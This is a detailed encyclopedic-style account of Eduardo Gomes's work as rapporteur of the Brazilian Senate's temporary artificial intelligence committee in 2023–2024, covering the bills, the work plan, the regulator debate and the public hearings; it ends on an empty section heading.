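# Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur of the Brazilian Senate's temporary committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA), 2023–2024

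## How the committee was created and Gomes became its rapporteur

On 15 August 2023 the Brazilian Senate, the upper house of Congress, created the Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil (CTIA), a temporary committee to examine the bills on artificial intelligence then before the Senate. Its members first met the next day and elected Senator Carlos Viana as chair, and Viana presented Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur (relator). A rapporteur studies the bills before a committee, writes the report on them and proposes the text for the vote. The Senate had given the committee up to 120 days, but the work took almost sixteen months. The members approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December.

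### What the committee and its rapporteur could decide

Bills in the Senate ordinarily go to permanent committees, each with its own field. A temporary internal committee has a single task and closes when it finishes that task or reaches its deadline, unless the plenary (the full body of senators) extends it. Like other committees, it debates bills, votes on them and holds public hearings under the Senado Federal's *Regimento Interno* (rules of procedure).

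As rapporteur, Gomes recommended which bills to approve, which to declare moot (prejudicado), meaning that they lapse because another text on the same matter has passed, and what to do with each amendment from other senators. He could also propose replacing a bill entirely with his own substitute text (substitutivo). These recommendations were only advice until the committee's members voted for them. Bills the committee approved then went to the Senate plenary and after that to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

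Committee chairs in the Senate convene the meetings, decide what comes to a vote and designate the rapporteur for each matter, as the Brazilian outlet O Mundo Diplomático explained. Gomes therefore could not decide when his report would be voted on. In July 2024, Viana, the committee's chair, opened a meeting by announcing that the members would not vote on the report that day. *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024), a Congresso em Foco news report from the same day, quotes Viana as saying that he made this decision himself, "as president of this committee".

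### The Commission of Jurists

A group of lawyers worked on the Senate's AI bills for most of 2022, before any committee of senators considered them. The Senate then had three general bills on AI, two from its own members and one from the Chamber of Deputies. According to Senado Federal (2022), the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA) on 17 February 2022 to draft a single substitute text for all three. It had eighteen members, none of them senators. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur.

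At the commission's closing meeting on 6 December 2022, Cueva listed the work it had done (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). The jurists had held twelve panels of public hearings over four days in April and May and received 102 written submissions. After the hearings, they had divided the subject among five working groups, and in June they had held a two-day international seminar. One member, Fabrício da Mota Alves, said the final report was more than 900 pages long. It included a draft law of just over 40 articles.

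Mendes had presented that draft five days earlier. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 1 December, she describes three pillars. Whatever the level of risk, people affected by an AI system would have rights against its supplier and operator, including rights to an explanation and to contest decisions with significant effects. The law would classify systems by risk and ban those posing excessive risk. Companies that supply or operate AI would have to adopt governance measures, with stricter ones for high-risk systems.

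The jurists approved the report on 1 December and handed it to Pacheco on 6 December, which he later gave as the approval date. Mendes described the approval as unanimous. Thiago Sombra, another member, called the text a starting point that would need further discussion and changes in the legislature. In February 2023 ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, and another organisation sent a joint letter asking the Senate not to vote on the report before a broad public consultation. The letter appears in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), the Senate's file on one of the three older bills. In May 2023 Pacheco introduced Bill 2338/2023, a general AI bill based on the jurists' draft.

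### Request 722/2023 and the members

Three months later, Pacheco wrote the formal motion (requerimento) that led to the CTIA's creation, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023). In its short justification, he praised the jurists' work and argued that to continue it, the Senate had to examine the AI bills and consolidate them as far as possible, so that the subject would get the seriousness Brazilians wanted for it. He named no particular danger from AI and did not explain why a permanent committee could not do the job.

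The request set the committee's size at thirteen full members and thirteen alternates and its term at up to 120 days. Its mandate covered the bills connected with the jurists' final report and any new bills on the matter. Pacheco listed five bills in the first group: the three that the jurists had worked on, Bill 5691/2019 on a national AI policy, and his own Bill 2338/2023. Because the mandate included new bills, the number Gomes had to consider grew while the report was still in draft.

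On 15 August, the Senate registered the request, approved it and named the members, according to the procedural record, Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023). Pacheco took no seat, but his party, the PSD, had three of the thirteen full members, more than any other. Viana's party, Podemos, and Gomes's, the Liberal Party, had two each. The MDB, União Brasil, the PDT, the PSB, the PP and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party (PT) had one each. Two of the full members had written bills that the committee was about to judge. Styvenson Valentim wrote both bills from 2019, and Veneziano Vital do Rêgo wrote Bill 872/2021.

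Most of the full members stayed to the end, but three senators were replaced just before the final vote on 5 December 2024. According to the Senate's membership list, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, Humberto Costa replaced Fabiano Contarato as the Workers' Party's full member on 2 December. On 4 December, Zenaide Maia replaced Daniella Ribeiro and Leila Barros replaced Weverton. Two alternates joined on the day of the vote.

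### The meeting of 16 August and the choice of Gomes

Marcos Pontes, a Liberal Party senator and former astronaut and minister of science and technology, opened the first meeting, which lasted eighteen minutes. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), he refers to an agreement that Viana would be chair and Pontes vice-chair, and asks the members to elect them by acclamation. Nobody objected. Viana took the chair and announced that, under an earlier agreement, the rapporteur would be Eduardo Gomes, who was just entering the room.

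The chair designates the rapporteur, so the members did not vote on Gomes. Senate records differ on the date of his designation. The transcript and the official result of the meeting, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 1ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023), are dated 16 August, although staff completed the result at 12:48 on 17 August. The notes to the membership list date both the election and Gomes's designation to 17 August. The later date probably comes from the paperwork. On 23 August, the committee formally assigned the bills to Gomes for a report.

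Gomes, a senator for the northern state of Tocantins, had already worked on the subject. The file on Bill 872/2021 shows that the Senate made Gomes, then in the MDB, plenary rapporteur for that bill on 25 May 2021. By the next afternoon senators had submitted seventeen amendments, and the bill came off the agenda. Gomes and other senators then requested a debate with outside guests, which took place on 16 July 2021 with twelve invitees from government, industry and academia. Senator Eduardo Girão, who presided, explained in Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021) that the amendments had widened the bill considerably and that the Senate wanted to study the subject in more depth. The plenary had still not voted on the bill when Gomes's appointment lapsed with the end of the legislature in December 2022.

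Gomes also helped create the Commission of Jurists. When Mendes presented the draft, she thanked Pacheco and Gomes for conceiving the commission and described Gomes as rapporteur of the Senate's AI bills. Five days later Bruno Bioni, another of the jurists, credited the same two senators with leading its creation. The two accounts agree and fit the record of Bill 872/2021, though thanks given on such occasions can overstate a person's role.

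It is still unclear why Gomes got the post in 2023. Nobody at the meeting gave a reason or described the terms of the agreement. Gomes thanked Viana for negotiating with Pacheco and the Senate's governing board (Mesa Diretora), so Pacheco may well have influenced who got which post. Gomes's work on the earlier bills is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference.

The Liberal Party, which opposed Lula's government, received both the vice-chair and the rapporteur's post. An opposition senator would therefore report on a bill by Pacheco, the president of the Senate. This was less surprising because the bill was not the government's and had grown out of a commission that Gomes had helped create.

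### The opening statements

In his first speech as rapporteur, Gomes said that when the debate began, early in his term, there had been a "certainty" that nobody could regulate AI. Then, some months before the meeting, the biggest players in the field, after investing heavily, had jointly asked for a pause. Gomes named no letter or company, but the timing fits the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems. He said the certainty now was that some regulation was necessary, and that it should be intelligent and deal with the adverse effects of AI without holding back the benefits to humanity.

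This argument relies on who had changed their minds rather than on anything an AI system had done. Gomes did not name any adverse effects or say what a law should do when the same system produces both a harm and a benefit.

Gomes said in the speech that he would write the report with Viana, Pontes and the other members, within the 120 days and with as many public hearings as the chair chose to hold. He said the jurists' stage had been important and the time had come for the various sectors to take part too (many had already spoken to the jurists in 2022). He said the goal was to send the Chamber of Deputies a solid proposal for regulation. He got the name of the jurists' rapporteur wrong, and asked for the floor again near the end of the meeting to correct it and credit Mendes.

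Viana, the chair, had been more specific about the risks. Viana said that many AI applications can evolve without explicit human intervention, so their creators often do not know exactly how the algorithm works, and worried that this made AI opaque, unpredictable and uncontrollable. Viana also mentioned racial discrimination in social programmes. Viana denied that anyone wanted to limit the technology's development, and said that the law should set limits out of respect for life, human beings and private data.

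Pontes, who as minister had taken part in the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, emphasised the opportunities AI offered. He said that technology transforms and creates jobs rather than taking them away. He argued that the law should prevent breaches of ethics and privacy without restricting the technology or the companies that build on it, because Brazil had to keep or improve its competitiveness. He described AI as an excellent adviser that collects and analyses data for a human, who makes the decision and is responsible for it.

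Viana was troubled by the opacity of AI systems, while Pontes was reassured by the role of human decision-making. These views are hard to reconcile, because a person who cannot see why a system recommends something has little basis for overruling it. Gomes spoke broadly of adverse effects and benefits, which accommodated both colleagues' views but left this difficulty for the drafting.

At the end of the meeting, Viana, the chair, invited the new committee to join the Senate's science and technology committee in hearing Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president of Google, who was coming to the Senate the following Wednesday. He had a formal request ready, the CTIA's first, but could not put it to a vote because the meeting had no power to make such decisions.

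## The bills before the committee and its work plan

On 16 August 2023, the day the committee first met, the Senate's presidency grouped six AI bills together and sent them to the committee. Four more bills were added in February 2024 and two were removed in June, leaving eight at the final vote. On 12 September 2023, Gomes told the committee that Pacheco's Bill 2338/2023 was the most mature of the proposals, and the members approved their work plan.

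### How joint processing works

Senators often file several bills on the same subject. If each bill went through the Senate alone, different committees could approve contradictory rules. The Senate's president can therefore order joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*) of related bills under article 48 of the rules of procedure. The attached bills go to the same committee, and one rapporteur covers them all in one report. The rapporteur usually recommends approving one bill, and the others become moot when it passes, even if no one argued against them. The rapporteur may copy parts of the other bills into the recommended one.

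On 13 July, a month before the committee existed, Senator Jorge Kajuru proposed processing Bill 5691/2019 jointly with Bills 2338/2023 and 21/2020 and the others already attached to them (Senado Federal, *Requerimento nº 671/2023*, 2023). The order of 16 August removed Bill 5691/2019 from the committee on communication and digital law, where Senator Rogério Carvalho had been the bill's rapporteur (Senado Federal, 2019).

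Because amendments stay with their bills, Gomes also had to deal with the seventeen that senators had submitted to Bill 872/2021 two years earlier. He summarises them in his draft report of June 2024, *Parecer* (Gomes, 2024). Senator Paulo Paim wanted public bodies and consumer businesses to study the effect on jobs before using AI. Two other senators wanted to ban AI systems that spread false news.

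### The eight bills

A bill's number includes the year it was filed. The table adds exact dates where the Senate's records include them, and the descriptions draw on Gomes's report.

| Bill | Author | Filed | Purpose | Attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2338/2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco | 3 May 2023 | General law on AI, with rights, risk categories, liability and supervision | 16 August 2023 |
| 21/2020 | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck | 2020, in the Chamber of Deputies; reached the Senate floor on 3 February 2022 | Foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and using AI | 16 August 2023 |
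| 5051/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | 2019 | Principles for the use of AI, which may only assist human decisions | 16 August 2023 |
| 5691/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | 25 October 2019 | National policy to encourage AI development | 16 August 2023 |
| 872/2021 | Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | 2021 | Ethical framework and guidelines for AI | 16 August 2023 |
| 3592/2023 | Senator Rodrigo Cunha | 2023, by 16 August | Consent for using AI to recreate the image or voice of dead people | 16 August 2023 |
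| 210/2024 | Senator Marcos do Val | 2024, by 21 February | Principles for AI, with individual rights such as choosing human service | 21 February 2024 |
| 266/2024 | Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | 2024, by 21 February | Rules for doctors, lawyers and judges who use AI | 21 February 2024 |

Pacheco had named the first five in Request 722/2023. Cunha's bill on dead people joined them a day later, and the two 2024 bills arrived while the committee was sitting. Members or alternates of the committee wrote five of the eight bills, including one by Cunha, an alternate, and two by Vital do Rêgo, a full member.

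Bill 21/2020 was the only bill before the committee that had already passed the Chamber of Deputies. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020) dates its first reading in the Senate to February 2022, two weeks before Pacheco set up the Commission of Jurists. Bill 21/2020 was the shortest route to a law, because it would have gone to the president of the republic for signature if the Senate had approved it unchanged. Pacheco's Bill 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the Chamber still had to review it. But under article 65 of the Constitution, an amended bill returns to the house where it started, and that house has the last word on the changes. Choosing Pacheco's bill therefore kept the last word for the Senate. Nobody at the September meeting mentioned this as a reason.

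The four older bills had six to ten articles each and consisted largely of principles and guidelines, but some of their provisions conflicted with Pacheco's bill. Valentim's Bill 5051/2019 made the person supervising an AI system liable for the damage it causes, whereas Pacheco's bill dealt with the liability of suppliers and operators. Bismarck's Bill 21/2020 left regulation to the bodies already responsible for each sector, while Pacheco's provided for a designated authority. Gomes had to resolve both differences, whichever bill he built on.

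The newer bills were mostly narrower. Cunha's required consent from the person while alive or, failing that, from the closest relatives, and gave heirs control over commercial use. Vital do Rêgo's Bill 266/2024 treated using AI in health care without a doctor's supervision as illegal practice of medicine. It also made court decisions drafted with AI void unless a judge reviewed them. Do Val's Bill 210/2024 was more general and included protection against unsafe systems and algorithmic discrimination.

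From February to June 2024 the group also included two bills by Senator Chico Rodrigues, a full member of the committee. Bill 145/2024 restricted advertising that uses AI to manipulate a person's image or voice. Bill 146/2024 raised criminal penalties, multiplying them by five for offences such as defamation when the offender uses AI to create or alter images, video or sound. Gomes recommended on 7 June and again on 18 June that both be declared moot, according to the Senate's file on Pacheco's bill (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Two days later, Rodrigues filed a request to detach Bill 146/2024 (Senado Federal, *Requerimento n° 472, de 2024*, 2024). He made a matching request for Bill 145/2024. The presidency granted both on 26 June and Bill 146/2024 went to the communication and digital law committee the same day (Senado Federal, 2024). The timing suggests that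 Rodrigues wanted to save the bills from lapsing with the rest.

### Bill 2338/2023 as Gomes presented it

The committee's second meeting, on 12 September 2023, lasted 33 minutes and had one agenda item, the work plan. Staff added the plan to the agenda papers, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 2ª Reunião* (2023), at 13:56, about an hour before the meeting opened. Gomes read the plan aloud at the meeting, beginning with an outline of the bills.

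He described Bill 2338/2023 as a set of general rules meant to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable AI systems. Like the jurists' draft, it combined rights for affected people with risk categories and governance standards. Regulation would become stricter as a system's potential harm to others increased. The bill's civil liability rules covered suppliers and operators, and applied to both financial and moral damage to individuals or groups.

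Companies could draw up codes of good practice and would have to report serious incidents. The federal executive branch would name an authority to apply the law. Gomes's outline did not cover the bill's treatment of excessive risk, the category for systems that the jurists had wanted to ban, but the plan listed prohibited practices as a subject for discussion.

His later report describes the original bill as having 45 articles in nine chapters. A supplier would make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk category, and specific rules would apply to systems with excessive or high risk. The chapter on supervision included penalties, measures to encourage innovation and a public database of high-risk AI. The law would take effect one year after publication.

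Gomes called the bill "the most mature legislative proposal on the subject so far", citing its origin in the jurists' draft and the wide consultation behind it. He repeated the phrase three weeks later in a request for hearings included in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 4ª Reunião* (2023).

Gomes's argument was about how well the bill had been prepared, and he did not compare its rules with those of its rivals. That comparison mostly supports him, since none of the other bills combined risk categories, incident reporting and supervision. But a well-prepared bill can still be wrong about liability or the regulator, and the jurists had held their hearings before ChatGPT's release brought generative AI to a mass public. Gomes himself treated the text as unfinished, calling it complex and saying it needed careful analysis, including of other countries' rules, so that Brazil would not become isolated.

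### The work plan

Gomes proposed that the committee start from the jurists' material, then collect written contributions and meet Brazilian and foreign specialists and others involved with AI. He presented the themes as an initial list for public hearings:

1. **Opening.** Presentation of the aims and themes.
2. **General aspects of AI.** Scientific and legal definitions, and the history of AI and its use in products and services.
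3. **Regulation abroad.** Comparison with the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Japan, South Korea and others; models of enforcement and coordination between regulators.
4. **Existing law and its gaps.** Prohibited practices, liability, privacy, transparency, automated decisions and how far they can be explained, equal access, bias and risks. The part on liability included human supervision and who is responsible when AI fails.
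5. **Impacts of AI and innovation.** Strategic importance for Brazil, economic competitiveness, innovation and the precautionary principle, and the labour market.
6. **Intellectual property.** Copyright exceptions for training AI, and copyright in works that AI systems create.
7. **Public services.** Advantages and disadvantages of AI in government, Congress and the courts; practical uses; and the risks of polarisation and fraudulent content.

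The first of these themes was the opening session, so only six were substantive. Much of the fourth followed the structure of Pacheco's bill. The plan also included copyright, as a separate theme, and the labour market, as an item, neither of which Gomes had mentioned when describing the bill.

The schedule allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions, then 15 days for Gomes to write his report. The committee would then hold meetings to read and discuss the report, and a final meeting to vote on it. Gomes gave no calendar dates and said that the number of hearings could change as needed.

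Gomes had told the members that he was concerned with "haste and precision, both at the same time", but the plan's timetable was too long for the committee's 120 days, which began on 15 August and ended on 13 December. Ninety days of hearings starting on 12 September would have lasted until 11 December, and Gomes's 15 days of writing until 26 December, before any discussion or vote. At the next meeting, on 20 September, Viana said that he and Gomes wanted all the hearings finished by the end of November, according to Senado Federal's transcript. Even then, there would have been no time for debate if Gomes took his full 15 days.

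Viana was more specific than the plan, saying that the committee's job now was to listen to people who develop and apply AI. He said the jurists' contribution was important but could not override growth and the development of new fields, and he worried that developers would leave Brazil if the law intimidated them. In his written method, Gomes promised a broader, democratic debate open to the various opinions of those involved. In his opening remarks, he asked for a balanced law that provided the minimum protection necessary and could coexist with innovation. He cited Brazil's general data protection law, which he considered a success, as a precedent.

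### The amendments by Pontes

Pontes proposed several changes once Gomes had finished. He wanted the theme on general aspects to include an item on technologies developed for AI, such as specialised software, quantum computing and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. He also proposed an item on AI in strategic sectors such as industry, health, security, education and agriculture. People from those sectors could explain how they used AI, what risks they had found and which rules they already followed. Two days later he signed requests for hearings on health and on several economic sectors; the requests are in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 3ª Reunião* (2023).

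His third addition was cybersecurity and sovereignty, under public services. Pontes said that AI combined with technologies such as quantum computing would make cybersecurity a very serious problem. Of the changes made that day, this one dealt most directly with a danger from AI.

Pontes also objected to the item that joined innovation with the precautionary principle. This principle generally allows lawmakers to act against a possible serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. Pontes took it to mean a warning about the risks of an activity. He accepted that the law should protect individuals' privacy and other interests, and he compared AI with nuclear technology, which has good uses in medicine and harmful ones elsewhere. But he thought that protecting the individual was enough, and that the law should not restrict innovations that respected this protection. Otherwise Brazil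 might restrict something that another country allowed, and end up importing it.

The point about imports has some force against limits on developing AI in Brazil. Such limits were a real possibility, because article 1 of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) covers the development of AI systems as well as their use. The point is weaker against limits on use, which apply equally to a foreign system once somebody operates it in Brazil. Pontes's barrier also works best for harms that people can identify in advance. Viana had warned in August that AI systems could be unpredictable even to their creators, and the precautionary principle is meant for such cases.

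Viana asked whether Pontes wanted to remove the principle. Pontes answered that he wanted only the context of innovation, and suggested the wording "artificial intelligence and innovation". It is unclear from the exchange whether the item was removed or only renamed.

Pontes had also proposed renaming the whole fifth theme "Applications of artificial intelligence", without "impacts" or "innovation". The final heading kept "innovation" but dropped "impacts", the word that most readily covered harm. Senator Izalci Lucas, in a hearing request of 4 October, cited section V of the plan as "Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Innovation".

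### Gomes's eighth theme and the regulator

Gomes accepted Pontes's suggestions and added a theme he said he had forgotten, the regulatory system. He expected the first clash after the law's approval to be over who would regulate AI. In Senado Federal's transcript, he says that none of Brazil's existing regulatory agencies could be left out, because AI concerns them all. He also says that the country needed to strengthen its data protection authority, the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), which he thought was perhaps the body "most aligned today" with the subject.

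The plan already had an item on enforcement and coordination between regulators, but as part of the comparison with other countries. Gomes's addition made the regulator a subject for the committee itself to consider. It also suggested a different approach from the bill he had just outlined, in which the executive would choose the authority later. Gomes argued that if the committee strengthened the ANPD while preparing the bill, the law could pass with a regulatory system already in place and with the backing of an elected Congress.

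There is a good case for this, because rights and reporting duties have little effect until somebody enforces them, and an executive that disliked the law could delay naming an authority. The ANPD also had experience with personal data, which many AI systems use, but it was less obviously suited to dealing with a faulty medical device or a trading system, for example, where the sector's own regulator knows more. Gomes's two points together suggest a shared system with the ANPD in a leading role, but he did not say how the agencies would divide the work or what powers, staff or money the ANPD needed.

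The members approved the plan with both senators' changes (Senado Federal, *Resultado da 2ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2023). Gomes's office filed the amended version under the dates 12 and 18 September, according to Senado Federal's record of the request that created the committee.

### Catastrophic risk and general-purpose models

Neither the plan Gomes read out nor the amendments proposed at the meeting had an item on catastrophic risk, humans losing control of AI systems, or general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Generative AI was not a named theme either, although the items on training data, AI-created works and fraudulent content relate to it. The environment, children and facial recognition were also missing from the list.

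The plan had an item called "Risks", the last of eight under existing law, with no further description. A witness could have raised any of these dangers there or when discussing human supervision, and Gomes had left the list open to additions. Still, the risks he and Pontes named were more familiar: bias, invasion of privacy, effects on work, fraudulent content, political polarisation and cyberattacks.

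Neither senator made loss of control over AI a subject of the hearings. This is a little surprising after the speeches of 16 August, when Viana had worried about uncontrollable AI and Gomes had cited the call for a pause. The open letter Gomes seems to have meant includes the question of whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

Pontes came closest to doing so on 28 November, when he submitted a complete 22-article alternative to Pacheco's bill. According to Gomes's summary, one chapter, with a single article, set out principles for protecting "the human species" and personal data.

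## The public hearings of 2023 and 2024

The committee held fourteen public hearings in two rounds. Ten took place between 17 October and 1 November 2023, while Gomes was collecting material for his report. The other four took place between 1 July and 4 September 2024, after he filed the June 2024 report. Ana Luíza Gomes counted 104 speakers, 89 of them outside guests, in *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil* (2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília.

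### How a hearing came about

To get a hearing, a senator first filed a written request. The chair put it on the agenda, the members voted on it, and the committee's staff arranged a date and contacted the guests. Pontes's Request 1/2023 was for a hearing on the effects of AI on universities and research institutions. According to Senado Federal's *Requerimento da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil n° 1* (2023), he filed it on 15 September, the members approved it on 20 September, and the hearing took place on 18 October. The four speakers were the director of the national laboratory for scientific computing, the director of a computing institute at the University of São Paulo, and two professors from other public universities.

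Pontes presented this request together with two others, one on health and one on industry, agriculture, government, finance and the courts. Nobody else asked to speak, and Viana took a symbolic vote on each, in which senators who agree stay as they are. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to Senado Federal's *3ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

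A single request could also cover several hearings. Gomes's Request 4/2023 covered at least five hearings in October 2023, and Pontes's Request 2/2024, dated 18 June 2024, covered the second round. Senators could file further requests to add speakers. Alessandro Vieira, an alternate member, did so for the hearing of 2 July 2024, and two civil-society speakers thanked him for their places.

### The hearings in order

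The Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) and the official results of the 7th, 9th, 10th and 11th meetings give the themes of the 2023 hearings held under Gomes's request. The table's 2024 entries come from the results of the 17th, 18th, 19th and 22nd meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Theme and some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 17 October 2023 | The jurists' final report; Laura Schertel Mendes, Fabrício da Mota Alves, Bruno Bioni, Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra |
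| 6th | 18 October 2023 | Universities and research institutions; André Ponce de Leon de Carvalho and Lisandro Granville |
| 7th | 19 October 2023 | General legal and technical aspects of AI; Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the ANPD |
| 9th | 24 October 2023 | Models of regulation in Brazil and abroad, enforcement, and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) |
| 10th | 25 October 2023 | Risks, innovation, competitiveness, education and jobs; the federal judge Caroline Somesom Tauk |
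| 11th | 26 October 2023 | Risk-based rules, liability, rights, human oversight and data protection; Rodrigo Badaró |
| 17th | 1 July 2024 | Categories of risk |
| 18th | 2 July 2024 | Bill 2338/2023 in general; Wagner Meira Júnior, Paula Guedes, Jean Paul Neumann and six others |
| 19th | 3 July 2024 | Governance of AI systems |
| 22nd | 4 September 2024 | Self-regulation and good practice; Courtney Lang, for a technology industry council |

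The remaining four hearings were part of the first round. The 8th meeting took place between 19 and 24 October, and the 12th, 13th and 14th on 31 October and 1 November. On 17 October, Pontes said the health sector would have its turn that week, so the 8th meeting was probably about health.

The records name a presiding senator for seven of the first-round hearings, and Viana presided at none of them. Pontes opened the first and then handed over to Gomes. Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) and the transcripts of the 10th and 12th meetings show Pontes presiding, while those of the 7th, 11th and 14th show Gomes. Gomes therefore often ran the discussion while serving as rapporteur.

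### Comparison with the work plan

The plan had allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions. The first round of hearings took sixteen days and ended fifty days after the plan's approval on 12 September. That was four weeks before the end of November, by which time Viana had wanted to finish.

The committee saved time by holding the hearings close together, and it kept the plan's main themes. Under Gomes's request, there was an opening hearing and one each on general aspects, regulation abroad, the core legal questions and the effects of AI. The regulator, a topic he added late, became part of the hearing on 24 October. The tight schedule left members little time to study one group's evidence before hearing the next.

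The July hearings were different because the speakers had a text to criticise. Gomes had already chosen the bill's structure, but the members had not voted, so he could still revise provisions and senators could still submit amendments. But on 2 July, Viana still intended to hold the vote on 4 July, one day after the last July hearing. According to the IAB, an institute of Brazilian lawyers, Gomes presented a new version on 4 July. The vote did not take place until December, which gave the July and September speakers more time to influence the text than Viana had planned.

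### Discrimination and the search for balance

All five speakers at the first hearing had belonged to the Commission of Jurists. Mendes, its rapporteur, argued that regulation should above all reduce errors and discrimination. In Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she explained how a system can learn discrimination from past decisions. Amazon had mostly hired men for certain jobs, and an AI system using those data reproduced the preference. She said AI must not worsen existing discrimination in a country with structural racism.

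Her most serious example was facial recognition by the police. She cited a survey by the researcher Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested through facial monitoring in Brazil were Black. This figure alone does not show how often the systems misidentified someone, or how much of the disparity came from the software rather than from where the police used it. Her argument does not depend on either point, because anyone who loses their liberty because of such a system needs to know the grounds and be able to challenge them.

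Mota Alves defended the jurists' draft against the idea that it competed with Bill 21/2020. He said the jurists had worked from that bill and improved it. He also considered the question of whether to regulate AI settled, since the Chamber of Deputies had already passed a bill.

Two days later, Lucas Borges de Carvalho, a project manager at the ANPD, said a regulator's main question was how to balance fundamental rights and innovation. He said the ANPD was working on a more concrete proposal and would present it to the committee soon. Nearly everyone at the hearings could accept his description of the problem, but in the passages Ana Luíza Gomes quotes, he does not say which should give way when the two conflict. The ANPD also had an interest in the outcome, since Eduardo Gomes had suggested in September that it was perhaps the body best suited to regulating AI.

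### Objections to the revised text

Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the committee on 2 July 2024 that the text had improved greatly since October. He welcomed the distinction between research and commercial operation and a planned committee of AI experts. He objected mostly to applying fixed duties to systems that keep changing (Senado Federal, *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024).

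He gave the example of article 32, which he understood to require a developer's guarantee for up to ten years. He said some systems have a new version every day and asked which version the guarantee would cover. Jean Paul Neumann, who spoke later for Assespro, a federation of information technology associations, described the same requirement as ten years of documentation. If Neumann's reading is right, the problem is smaller, because a company can keep records of each version, although it would still bear the cost.

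Meira Júnior also pointed to a conflict between explaining a system and protecting intellectual property. The text required understandable information but repeatedly made exceptions for developers' property, without defining the term. An explanation that satisfies one user may also not make sense to another. He feared that oversight and repeated impact assessments could cost more than running the system itself.

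Neumann made a similar argument for companies. He said the proposal was very restrictive and that existing data protection, consumer and other laws already reduced the risks. He wanted a law based on general principles. He warned that small firms might be unable to pay for impact assessments and specialists, which would favour large companies, and that Brazil could become dependent on foreign technology. To show how fast the field was moving, he said training the first Transformer model had cost $930, while Google's Gemini Ultra had cost nearly $200 million.

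These figures support his point about speed, but they are weak evidence about the cost of complying with the bill. Paula Guedes, speaking for the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, had already addressed that cost by citing a European Commission study. It estimated that only 5% to 15% of AI systems would count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, with extra costs of 5% to 10% for those not already regulated. She also said that critics had overlooked the bill's section on small companies and startups. Her numbers were forecasts for a different law in a richer market. Neither speaker had an estimate for Brazil, which the committee needed to judge between them.

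Guedes supported the June text but wanted two urgent changes: putting credit scoring back on the high-risk list, and removing the police and criminal justice exceptions from the ban on real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Viana replied that the technology might improve and that the law should not stop a school from identifying its own members by camera, which did not fully address her objection to police exceptions in public spaces. Gomes listened to the objection but gave more weight to a technical request from the Ministry of Justice, saying that the text had met it while narrowing the permitted use.

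### Gomes on elections, free speech and "hundreds" of hearings

At the start of the same hearing, Gomes said Brazil was ready to vote on a text that dealt only with regulating AI. "You can't mix it with elections, you can't mix it with freedom of expression," he said. He compared the country to a house of 230 million residents on a street with 8 billion neighbours, some of them nosy. He also thought an AI law should ideally change every six months, which was impossible because it had to be voted on.

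In October, Mendes had instead urged the senators to consider how AI could spread disinformation and manipulate voters in the 2024 municipal elections. Gomes's own text also came closer to these subjects than his remark suggests. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders, who spoke the same afternoon, praised it for protecting the integrity of information and noted that it treated some systems that recommend content on a large scale as high-risk.

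Gomes may have meant that an AI law should not set campaign rules or decide what people are allowed to say. Such a law could still regulate how a company's system distributes content. But regulating distribution is hard to separate from regulating speech in practice, because a company that has to reduce risks to democracy may change which posts people see. Gomes did not say how he would separate them.

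In his closing remarks, he said that everyone who had criticised the report had contributed to it, and that he had asked the Senate's consultants to contact all the speakers for further suggestions. He called the effect on work one of AI's most serious and promised more conversations with Carlos Coninck Júnior, a lawyer for the trade union confederation CUT. Coninck wanted the text to give unions a larger role and do more to keep workers in their jobs.

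Gomes had also said that the process, from the Commission of Jurists onwards, had gone through "hundreds of public hearings". The records support a much smaller number. The jurists held twelve panels and the committee held its twelfth hearing on 2 July, for a total of 24. Badaró, now speaking for the Brazilian bar association, gave a similar figure that afternoon: more than 26 hearings and more than 120 speakers, besides an international seminar and a plenary debate. Even with the committee's last two hearings and the twelve that Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted in the Chamber of Deputies between May and September 2025, the total is only 38. Gomes may have been thinking of individual speeches, or of the many outside events he attended.

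### The 2026 dissertation on the transcripts

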